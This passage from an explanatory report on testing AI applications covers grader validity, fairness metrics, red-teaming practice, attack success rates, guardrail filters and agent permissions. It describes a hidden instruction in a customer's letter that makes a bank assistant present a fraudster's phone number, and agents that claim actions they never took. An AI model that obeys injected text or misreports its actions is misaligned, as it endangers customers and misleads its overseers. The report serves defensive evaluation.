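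These figures are respectable, but a useless grader can score just as well when failures are rare. If 4% of the bank's answers are failures, a grader that passed everything would agree with people 96% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that could arise by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the grader's kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. Kappa doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms, so the bank should also ask for sensitivity and specificity.

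Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Making the grader 64 times larger did not close the gap. If the bank calibrates its grader against labels from call-centre staff, it may learn little about whether its lawyers would accept the same answers.

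A grader's verdicts may also match people's for the wrong reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid grader's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the quality being graded unchanged, and must change when a small edit alters that quality. They found that programs using only an answer's surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The bank could run a simple version of their test by reformatting a correct answer, which should still pass, and then changing $25 to $15, which should make it fail.

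### What the grader should measure

Sometimes there is no single right verdict, as with the bank's reply about paying off a loan early. Evaluators usually ask each person to choose pass or fail, treat the majority verdict as correct, and pick the grader that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can pick the wrong grader, because people who find both verdicts reasonable but have to choose one may choose differently from a grader in the same position.

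Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research tested five commercial language models as graders of toxic comments. The grader they selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for cases where more than one verdict could be reasonable. The alternative to the usual method is to let people mark every verdict they consider reasonable. If the bank's staff often mark both verdicts, the requirement probably needs rewriting. Microsoft also states in its transparency report that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations that use one AI system to grade another.

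Microsoft's researchers treat this as a measurement problem that social scientists have faced for decades. Before measuring a broad idea such as fairness, a team has to define what counts as an example of it, which the researchers call systematization. The bank's ban on "personal financial advice" needs such a definition. Stating the early repayment charge is presumably allowed and telling a customer to repay the loan is not, but someone still has to decide whether "many people in your position choose to repay early" counts as advice.

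Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could draft such definitions for hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, with one expert assessing each. For hate-based rhetoric, the AI drafts scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, but so did a definition taken from earlier human work. For empathy, a draft from a single prompt scored 4 for clarity, while one from a more elaborate process with several simulated experts scored 1. Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, are too few to settle which method is better, but the low scores are a good reason for people to edit the drafts.

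ASSERT, Microsoft's free testing software, builds on this work. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how it works:

1. ASSERT turns a written requirement into a detailed definition and a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit.
2. It generates test cases across conditions that the developer chooses, such as the type of customer or the tools available.
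3. It runs the cases and records the trace, which includes the application's tool calls and intermediate decisions as well as its final answer.
4. A language model grades each trace and gives a reason, the rule it applied, and the turn or action that justified its verdict.

Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house method on five behaviours and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. Its graders typically agreed with people 80% to 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. The results are encouraging, though Microsoft chose both the baseline and the behaviours. Microsoft cautions that vague requirements still produce vague tests, that synthetic conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that a good result does not replace human review.

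In Microsoft's worked example, ASSERT tests a travel-planning agent in five scenarios. The agent refuses too much in two (40%) and breaks a policy in three (60%). Reporting the two rates separately shows that the agent errs in both directions, which a single average would hide. But three violations in five scenarios are compatible with a true violation rate of anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

### Comparing groups of people

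Fairness tests compare results between groups. When a system selects people, for example for a job interview or a loan, a common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a lender's software approves 30% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, the ratio is 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines, treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign.

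The ratio is easy to calculate, but it does not measure whether the software approved the right people. A lender could achieve a perfect 1.0 by approving creditworthy applicants from one group and random applicants from the other. The ratio can also swing widely in small samples. With 20 applicants in each group, the rates above mean six approvals in the first and eight in the second, so one more approval in the first group would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.875.

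The four-fifths rule can also look reassuring when nearly everyone succeeds. Suppose the bank's testers apply the rule, which normally compares selection rates, to the assistant's rates of correct answers. Customers who write in broken English get correct answers 95% of the time, and others get them 98% of the time. The ratio is 0.97, well above four-fifths. But customers who write in broken English get wrong answers two and a half times as often (5% versus 2%), and the gap of 3 percentage points exceeds the bank's limit of 1 percentage point.

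A difference in error rates therefore suits the assistant better, but the bank needs enough questions to measure it. If about 2% of answers are wrong, measuring the gap to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,500 independent questions for each group. The bank should also check the grader separately on each group's conversations, because a grader that misreads broken English could create or hide a gap.

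The cloud providers' standard tools offer limited help with such comparisons. Microsoft's built-in evaluators include one for hateful or unfair content, and AWS has a metric for stereotyping, but both check for bad content within a response. Neither provider lists a measure that compares selection rates or error rates between groups, so a customer would have to sort the results by group and compare the rates itself.

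### Grading an agent's steps

For an agent that takes actions, testers can grade the outcome, the steps or both. For example, the second version of the bank's assistant can change a customer's address. An outcome test checks whether the customer's record shows the right address at the end. It would pass even if the agent changed the address without first verifying the customer's identity, which would be a serious security problem. Grading the steps in the trace would reveal the missing verification.

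The providers split this work between several graders. Google Cloud's measure of task success is based on the results visible in the conversation and the agent's own confirmations, so an agent that announced an address change without making it might pass. Separate metrics cover whether the agent chose the right tools and filled in their inputs correctly, and whether it took its steps in a sensible order and coped with errors. Testers can also check the customer's record itself after the test, so they don't have to trust the agent's account.

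Another method compares the agent's actions with a reference list. One Google Cloud metric is the share of listed actions that the agent took. Suppose the list is "verify identity, change address" and the agent does both, then orders a card that nobody requested. The agent still scores 100%, because extra actions don't affect the score. A test that requires an exact match would catch the extra card, but it would also fail an agent that took a different but acceptable route. A sensible test for the bank would combine a check on the final record, a short list of required steps and a list of forbidden ones.

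Even detailed grading is useless if nobody uses it in the release decision. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Since the gate caught none of the 23, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its sensitivity at about 13%. The correction formula cannot fix this, because the output of a grader that never flags anything contains no information about the true failure rate.

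Many of the defects were visible only across several turns. In one test conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge whether the reply is safe, a grader has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart, not just assess the tone of the final message.

The language model that graded the conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the grader filed all but one of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such errors. The release gate did not use those scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues studied a single product, so their figures may not apply elsewhere. Other companies can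 look for the same fault with little effort by planting a few known failures in a test run and checking that the gate stops the release.

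## Searching for failures with red teams

Red teams look for failures that nobody thought to put in a test set. The testers, usually helped by software, adjust their approach based on how the application responds.

### How an exercise runs

The red team and the product's owner first agree on what the testers may touch. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, describe the rules at Google, where Fabian directs red teaming. Testers may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, and they may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They may never touch real customer data, so they create fake accounts to attack. They also log everything they do, which helps Google's defenders tell an exercise from a real attack. Afterwards the two sides use the log to compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed.

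The team then decides whom to imitate. Google's testers define an attacker's identity, abilities and goals. Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who mean no harm, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). They think a harmful output is probably worse when it comes from an innocent question than when the same output comes from an attack.

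In the illustration, the bank has a security specialist, a call-centre clerk, a fraud investigator and a debt adviser spend a week testing a copy of its assistant with some invented customers. They imitate a fraudster who wants customers to ring a false phone number, and a worried customer who pastes in a whole letter from a debt collector.

They start by testing by hand. The security specialist hides an instruction in a letter, and on the sixth attempt the assistant presents a phone number from the letter as the bank's. A program then writes 200 variations of the letter with different wording, lengths and layouts. Eighteen work, and 15 of those are long letters, which gives the engineers a clue to the cause.

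The team rates the finding as severe because a customer who calls the number could lose their savings, even though few customers will paste in such a letter. The report includes the exact text, the version of the assistant, the number of attempts that worked and the likely harm. After the engineers make a fix, the testers try the original letter again and write new ones, because it is easy to block one letter without fixing the underlying weakness. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and fixing, which it calls break-fix cycles.

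### Why a red team cannot give a failure rate

The 9% success rate (18 of 200) doesn't measure how often customers will encounter the problem, because the program built its variations from a letter that had already worked, while customers mostly paste in ordinary letters. A different starting letter might have produced a rate of zero or 50%.

The number of findings is also a poor guide. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* points out that a long list of failures may mean the testers were more thorough or tried new kinds of attack.

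A red-team exercise can establish that a kind of failure exists, and one reproducible example is enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The bank needs a separate measurement to find out how common the failure is. Its staff could collect several hundred real customer letters and count how often the assistant passes on a phone number from one of them.

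An exercise that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far such a result should change anyone's mind. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the team would break an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it would break an acceptably safe one. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe should be multiplied by:

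(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%, a clean result reduces the odds to a ninth of what they were. If the team would break either kind of system 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence either way. A red team that can break anything therefore can't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur, who works at a security company, made up these rates to show the principle. Companies rarely know the real rates for their own teams, and estimating how many failures a team has missed is itself difficult.

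### Microsoft's first 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products. Some of these products were standalone models, which customers typically reach over the internet. Others were applications and features, including plug-ins and copilots (Microsoft's name for assistants built into other software). The team concentrated on application security in 2021 and has since also looked increasingly for harmful content.

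Bullwinkel and colleagues break every finding into the same parts: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the methods they use, the weakness that lets the methods work, and the impact. Here are two of their cases:

| | Image generator | Video-processing application |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | An average user | An attacker |
| **Method** | Ask for pictures of people without stating their gender | Upload a specially made video file |
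| **Weakness** | Bias in the model | An outdated software component |
| **Impact** | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes | Possible access to internal systems |

For the image generator, the testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss". They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss would not have shown a pattern, so here the testers had to count. The published account includes four of the pictures but no totals.

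In the video application, an attacker could trick an old component into sending requests to internal systems. This flaw had nothing to do with AI. The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

The paper's main advice is to start from a possible harm and work back to the ways someone might cause it. Testers should also consider what a model can do. A small model may not understand instructions hidden in an unusual encoding, so testing it with them wastes time. Larger models in the Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but can also make it easier to manipulate into breaking its rules.

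Simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated mathematical ones, and the most effective attacks combined several weaknesses across a whole application. The authors doubt that anyone can make these systems completely secure, so they aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

This is the most informative of the three cloud providers' accounts, but the red team was describing its own work and chose the cases. The team doesn't report how many risks it found, how serious they were or how many the product teams fixed. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

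The team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, exceeding its total for the almost four years that the paper covers. Microsoft has also formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents.

### What PyRIT automates

Microsoft's team could not keep up with the number of products by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free set of software tools for red teams. A tester chooses an objective and combines the parts needed to pursue it:

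- collections of prompts to start from
- converters that rewrite a prompt, for example in another encoding
- attack strategies, in which a program adapts its next message to the application's last reply
- scorers that judge the replies, including pictures and other media

The software can repeat an attack many times, which helps testers estimate how often that attack works. In the bank's exercise, a tool like this would have written the 200 letters and checked the assistant's replies.

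Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated scoring works well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It is less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has called in specialists. For chatbots that talk to people in distress, the team is drawing up guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. People also have to decide which risks deserve attention. Some testers will read a lot of disturbing material, and the team urges companies to let them step away from it and to support their mental health.

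### What Google and Amazon disclose

Google has one red team for security and another for harmful content. In Fabian and Rosenblatt's experience, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a product gives the model access to sensitive information or the ability to act. Google's testers write up each simulated attack as a narrative and share it with the relevant internal teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt give a good idea of the rules but describe no specific findings.

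Amazon explains more about what it does with its findings in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), its technical report on a group of its own models. The report says the company's ordinary test sets contain requests whose harmful purpose is plain, and red teamers test what happens when someone disguises the purpose. For this work, Amazon uses its own staff, outside experts and automated tools. When they find a weakness, the company collects examples with a similar meaning and uses them in later training. It also updates its internal test sets to check whether old failures have returned. Amazon needs to keep the training and test examples apart, or a model could pass because it had already seen the answers.

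*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government. It gave Amazon no credit for reporting on adversarial testing because Amazon had described its methods "but not the results".

### The 139 findings of October 2024

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI, had outsiders attack several companies' products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Its paper does not name its US government partner, but Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had already identified NIST as its partner in the programme.

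Humane Intelligence recruited the testers through an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled and that the organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers. One invitee, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to get around the safeguards.

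The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says around 40 researchers spent two days testing a platform for building AI models, a video avatar generator, a security product and Meta's Llama model. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some systems disclosed personal data, and Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English.

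Microsoft's team got a more encouraging result when it tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well, though the team warned that this might not hold for languages with less text to learn from. The failures the Arlington testers found in Marathi, Telugu and Gujarati fit that warning, but the testers also found failures in Russian, and they were testing a different model.

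The testers also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for planning attacks. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague.

The participants wrote a report, but the government did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the government withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment.

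The findings still do not appear to have been officially published. In September 2025 the participant wrote in *unofficial publication* that the report "was never published". The organisers' paper, released in October 2025, describes how the exercise worked but does not list the 139 findings. NIST has published a report on a related pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, but it covers seven other applications from five organisations.

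Even a full list would not show whether the four products were unusually weak, because 30 or 40 skilled people might find dozens of failures in almost any product in two days.

### How the team and its instructions affect the results

Critics object that a red team's results depend on who is in it, how long they have and what they are told to look for. Kennedy and colleagues add that a company's own testers may be too alike and may favour the company's definitions of harm over those of its users.

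Red-teaming exercises differ in how they are run. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some used crowdworkers, while others used licensed professionals, and instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words.

To measure the effect of the instructions, the researchers rewrote five real sets into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The kind of harm named in the instructions, such as physical or psychological harm, mattered almost as much as which model was attacked.

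These figures make the effect of examples and definitions look more certain than it is, because the instructions that included them also differed in other ways. The attacker was a program, and people may respond differently. But the study supports the general criticism. If a report lists few psychological harms, the testers may not have been told to look for any.

Using several red teams is an obvious way to find more failures. Instructions are easy to change, and a second team with different experience may notice problems the first missed.

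### When attack success rates can be compared

The example bank's security threshold allows at most one success per 100 attempted attacks. This attack success rate means little until the bank specifies the attacks and the number of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly fail, but a fraudster who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

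Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, show how much the number of attempts can affect the reported success rate. An earlier study had sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and reported a success rate of 31% with one attempt per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues made 50 attempts per prompt, with the model set to vary its answers more, and counted a prompt as successful if any attempt worked. Their rate was 83%. They used a different automated grader but expected the two to agree in most cases. A company could therefore make the same model look safe or dangerous by changing the number of attempts.

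The prompts may also be poor. The same collection had ten prompts about political activities that were meant to break AI companies' rules, but the researchers judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Another prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

Grader errors can distort comparisons between systems, just as they can distort failure rates. In one worked example, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the grader misses more successful attacks on the first and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

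A company can still use success rates to compare two versions of its own product if it uses the same attacks and the same number of attempts, and checks the grader on both versions. In the illustration, the bank could rewrite its threshold to cover a fixed list of 500 attacks, try each one ten times, and count an attack as successful if any attempt works. It would still need people to look for new attacks, because its engineers will gradually learn to block the ones on the list.

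### Why findings often stay private

Companies have a reasonable argument for withholding details, since a published attack can help criminals before anyone has fixed the weakness. Feffer and colleagues keep their raw attacks private and offer them to researchers and the affected companies on request. But they argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were told to do. If a company cannot release its instructions word for word, it can still describe their length, the harms they named and whether they included examples.

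The risk of helping criminals doesn't justify withholding all findings. Microsoft published its case about the outdated video component after the engineers had fixed it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has published lessons from a later contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

A customer can also ask for more than a supplier makes public. For example, before signing a contract for a model, a bank could ask under a confidentiality agreement who tested the model, for how long and with what instructions. It could also ask how many severe findings are unresolved.

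## Fixing or containing what the tests find

When a test reveals a failure, the company has to judge how serious it is, find the cause, choose a mitigation and test again. A mitigation is any change meant to make a failure rarer or less harmful. Few mitigations remove a failure completely, so someone also has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk.

### Triage and finding the cause

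In triage, staff confirm that a finding is real, rate its severity and assign it to someone, with a deadline. Some reports describe behaviour that breaks no requirement or nobody can reproduce. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In the company's breakdown of cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 7.4% were not safety harms, and staff could not reproduce another 4.5%.

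In the illustration, the bank's red team hid an instruction in a letter, and the assistant presented a fraudster's phone number as the bank's. The engineers look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. When they shorten the 15 long letters in which the attack worked, it fails in 12 of them. They conclude that the model fails to distinguish the bank's text from other text when the input is long. They also notice that nothing in the application checks whether a phone number belongs to the bank.

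The bank's other failures have other causes. The wrong transfer fee, for example, came from an old page, not the model. The team therefore needs to know the cause of a failure before deciding which part of the application to change.

### Training data and fine-tuning

A model's developer can remove harmful examples from the training data, which makes the model less able to produce similar content. The developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good responses. A fix at this level protects every application built on the model.

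*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of data and computing power and is too slow to keep up with changing policies. The paper adds that the resulting good behaviour can be superficial, so that an unusual request still gets a harmful answer. Training that fixes one fault can also cause another, so the developer has to repeat its other tests.

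The example bank rents its model and cannot change the original training data. It could pay to fine-tune a copy, but teaching the model this year's fees would be pointless because the bank would have to do it again when the fees changed.

### Instructions and trusted sources

Every application built on a language model has system instructions, text that the deployer puts before each conversation. Changing them takes minutes. The bank could add a line telling the assistant never to present a phone number from a customer's document as its own. The model will usually follow that line, but the original attack worked because the model sometimes did not follow its instructions. Each new line can also conflict with an older one, and a long list of prohibitions can make an assistant refuse to answer reasonable questions.

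Microsoft uses a related technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted content so the model can distinguish it from trusted text. In the illustration, the application would mark the pasted letter as text to read, not instructions to follow. This makes the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, but it could still do so despite the marking.

The usual remedy for wrong facts is retrieval, in which the model answers from trusted documents, as the bank's assistant does. Microsoft's Licensing Navigator answers more than 1,000 questions a week from employees about the company's licence terms. It draws on the official terms and over 300 selected web pages, and links each answer to the relevant clause so readers can check it. Copilot Health shows cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

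The main drawback of retrieval is that someone has to keep the documents current. It fails when a page is out of date, when the search misses the right page or when the model misreads it. Microsoft says selecting the sources reduces the risk of inaccurate answers, but it gives no error rate with or without them for either product, so a customer cannot tell from these examples whether retrieval removes most wrong answers or only a few.

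The bank can measure the effect on its own assistant by asking the same questions before and after a change. Suppose it cleans up its document collection and wrong answers to 2,000 fee questions fall from 38 to 9. Comparing the answers one by one shows that the change corrected 34 answers but introduced 5 new errors. The bank would miss those five if it looked only at the total, and they may have a single cause, such as a page someone deleted by mistake.

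### How a filter trades one error for another

A guardrail is a filter or rule around the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Some filters look for forbidden words or for patterns such as a card number. Others use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and block anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

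Suppose an application receives one million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 harmful requests | 4,500 | 500 |
| 995,000 harmless requests | 9,950 | 985,050 |

About 69% of the blocked requests are harmless. The filter blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. For at least half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to block no more than 0.45% of harmless requests.

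Filters differ widely in how they make this trade. Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had already got past some model's safeguards.

The first platform's input filter caught 53% of the malicious prompts and blocked 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second caught 91% and blocked 0.6%, and the third caught 92% and blocked 13.1%. If these rates held for the million requests above, the third platform would stop about 80 more harmful requests than the second but block about 124,000 more harmless ones. Even the 80 could easily be due to chance, because the second platform caught 112 of the 123 malicious prompts and the third caught 114.

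The rates would not be exactly the same in another application. Of the 131 harmless prompts that the third platform blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. A bank whose customers ask about interest might see more false blocks, while a travel company might see fewer.

Companies often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If it caught 90% of the remaining 500 harmful requests, only 50 would get through. But two filters that look for similar things tend to miss the same requests, so more than 50 would probably get through. In the Palo Alto Networks test, the three platforms' output filters stopped only two, one and zero malicious attempts, partly because the model had already refused many of the requests, leaving nothing in those cases for the filters to block.

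The filters are cheap to run. At the prices in Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, checking a million conversations of 2,000 characters each would cost roughly $50 with Google's product, $300 with Amazon's and $760 with Microsoft's. The bigger problem is that blocking leaves some customers without an answer. A block can also cause a failure. If a customer of the example bank mentions suicide and a filter replaces the reply with "I can't help with that", the assistant hasn't given the crisis number it is required to give.

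### What tests of cloud filters have found

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell filters to customers who build their own applications. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails also works with models hosted elsewhere. Amazon advertises that Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is a best case, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the product also blocks harmless content.

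Outsiders have tested these products, but most of the testers had something to sell. Wavestone is a consultancy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, work for the maker of a competing filter, which came first in their test. Some of Kang's colleagues work at a guardrail company. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. The results for Amazon's and Microsoft's filters depended heavily on what the testers fed into them:

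| Harmful inputs | Caught by Amazon's filter | Caught by Microsoft's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks (Wavestone) | 95% to 97% | 95% to 97% |
| 852 prompts from public collections (Li) | 87% | 84% |
| 68 real incidents (Le Jeune) | Not tested | 49% |
| Violations of finance rules (Kang) | 53% | 0% |

Wavestone found that Google's filter, Model Armor, also blocked between 95% and 97% of the automated attacks.

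A plausible reason for the low figures in the last two rows is that cloud filters mostly look for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and attempts to override the model's instructions. A request for help with insider trading need not contain any of these. Le Jeune and colleagues add that a filter cannot detect a false statement without access to the facts, and that a general filter does not include a company's own rules. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved misinformation. At the example bank, a standard filter would therefore do almost nothing about wrong fees or forbidden financial advice.

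How well open filters work also depends on the subject. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Google's ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and 1.3% of harmless ones. Kang and colleagues tested a model of the same name and size on finance violations, and it caught none.

The rate of false blocks also depends on the inputs. Li and colleagues found that Amazon's filter wrongly blocked 10% of 166 harmless prompts and Microsoft's blocked 14%. These prompts came from collections of harmful material and were ambiguous by design, so ordinary customers would see fewer false blocks. In the test with real incidents, the researchers rewrote each of the 68 conversations so that the AI behaved properly, and Microsoft's filter flagged only one of the rewrites. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrail models, one of the better-balanced filters missed 9.6%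 of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. Its miss rate is close to that in the worked example above, but its false-block rate is nine times as high.

A company can also give its own rules to a general language model and ask it to act as the filter. When Le Jeune and colleagues gave GPT-4o their list of hazards, it flagged 61 of the 68 harmful conversations and 5 of the 68 corrected ones. They had drawn up the list from the same kind of incidents, which probably helped. A large model also costs more and takes longer to answer than a small filter.

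How well a filter works also depends on the language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 filters and general models in seven Southeast Asian languages. On a 100-point measure of how well a filter separates harmful from harmless text, scores were 5 to 6 points lower on average than in English, and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. If the bank has customers who write in Tagalog, it should measure the filter's errors separately for them.

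Filters of every kind catch less when attackers deliberately disguise their requests.

Some of these products have changed since the tests, and Microsoft says it has improved its defences against hidden instructions. A buyer should therefore treat the published figures as a reason to run its own test. A bank would learn more from a test with a few hundred real customer questions and a few hundred examples of what it wants to stop than from any of these studies.

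### MAI-Image, layer by layer

Microsoft reports combining several mitigations for its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. The main risks it identified were explicit violence, nudity and harm to children.

As a first layer of protection, the teams removed material such as explicit violence and images of child sexual abuse from the training data, so that the models would be less likely to learn to depict such things in detail.

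The second layer was a cycle of testing and fixing. The team first tested MAI-Image-1 without filters, and hostile prompts produced what Microsoft calls "a limited set" of harmful images. It then turned on filters for prompts and images, which showed "strong baseline performance". In tests with the company's own attack prompts, a "small subset" of images needed a closer look, so the team added more detectors. The improved filters blocked more images in a public benchmark, and the company describes the remaining cases as "highly ambiguous".

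The child-safety review described earlier came last. After it, the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. This was surely the right choice, because a sexualised picture of a child is a serious harm and a user who cannot get a picture of people on a trampoline loses only a minute or two. But Microsoft does not report how many harmless pictures the stricter setting blocks or how many harmful ones it prevents, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a milder setting would have worked nearly as well.

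MAI-Image-2 used the same filters. Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 of its pictures and found "a very small number" that were potentially harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft concluded that the risk was low. Four such pictures would be a rate of about 2,000 per million, and 20 would be about 10,000 per million. Microsoft also reports that its filters blocked all sexualised content involving children, but it doesn't say how many times the testers tried to produce it.

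The third layer depends on where people use the model. On Foundry, its platform for developers, Microsoft added filters for requests and pictures, with stricter rules for images of children. In Bing Image Creator, its consumer product, one program checks the prompt and another checks the finished picture. For doubtful prompts, the application can also send the model extra instructions to produce a safer picture, which avoids some outright refusals.

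The sequence is sensible, and few companies describe theirs in this much detail. The account would be far more useful if it gave the failure rate after each step, because readers could then see which layers reduced failures the most and whether the later ones reduced them any further.

### Limits on tools and permissions

An agent can do damage only through its tools, so a company can limit which tools it may use, whose records it may reach and how much it may spend. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. Microsoft sells products that give each agent an identity, define what it may do under which conditions and let an administrator block it.

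The example bank could stop an attacker from combining an address change with a card order by blocking the second version of its assistant from ordering a card within 14 days of an address change. No wording in a pasted document can get around that rule. The drawback is that customers who have just moved and lost their card would have to phone the bank.

These limits fail when nobody foresees the harmful sequence, or when an attacker can do harm with actions the agent is allowed to take. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent, has only its user's permissions, but if that user can read the whole company's payroll, the agent can too. Limits also tend to loosen over time, because every restriction blocks some legitimate task and someone will ask for an exception.

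### Human approval

Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, shows its actions in the conversation as it works, and warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions in outside content.

The agent skips the approval step if the user's original request already gave permission. This makes the product less tiresome to use but removes a check. Suppose a user tells the agent to summarise a report and email the summary to a client. If the report contains a hidden instruction that changes the summary, the agent may send the altered version without asking, because the user has already approved the email. Microsoft does not report how often users reject a proposed action, or how often they approve one they should have rejected.

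Having a person approve everything an AI system does is rarely practical. If a clerk spent one minute checking each of the example bank's million monthly conversations, the bank would need about 110 full-time clerks. Companies therefore require human approval only for actions that are rare, serious or hard to reverse.

People are also unreliable at catching a machine's mistakes. They tend to trust automated output too much, which researchers call automation bias and observed long before language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several experiments. In 1999, researchers found that flight crews with automation followed recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less than they did without it. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In another experiment, showing people a computer-generated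 risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

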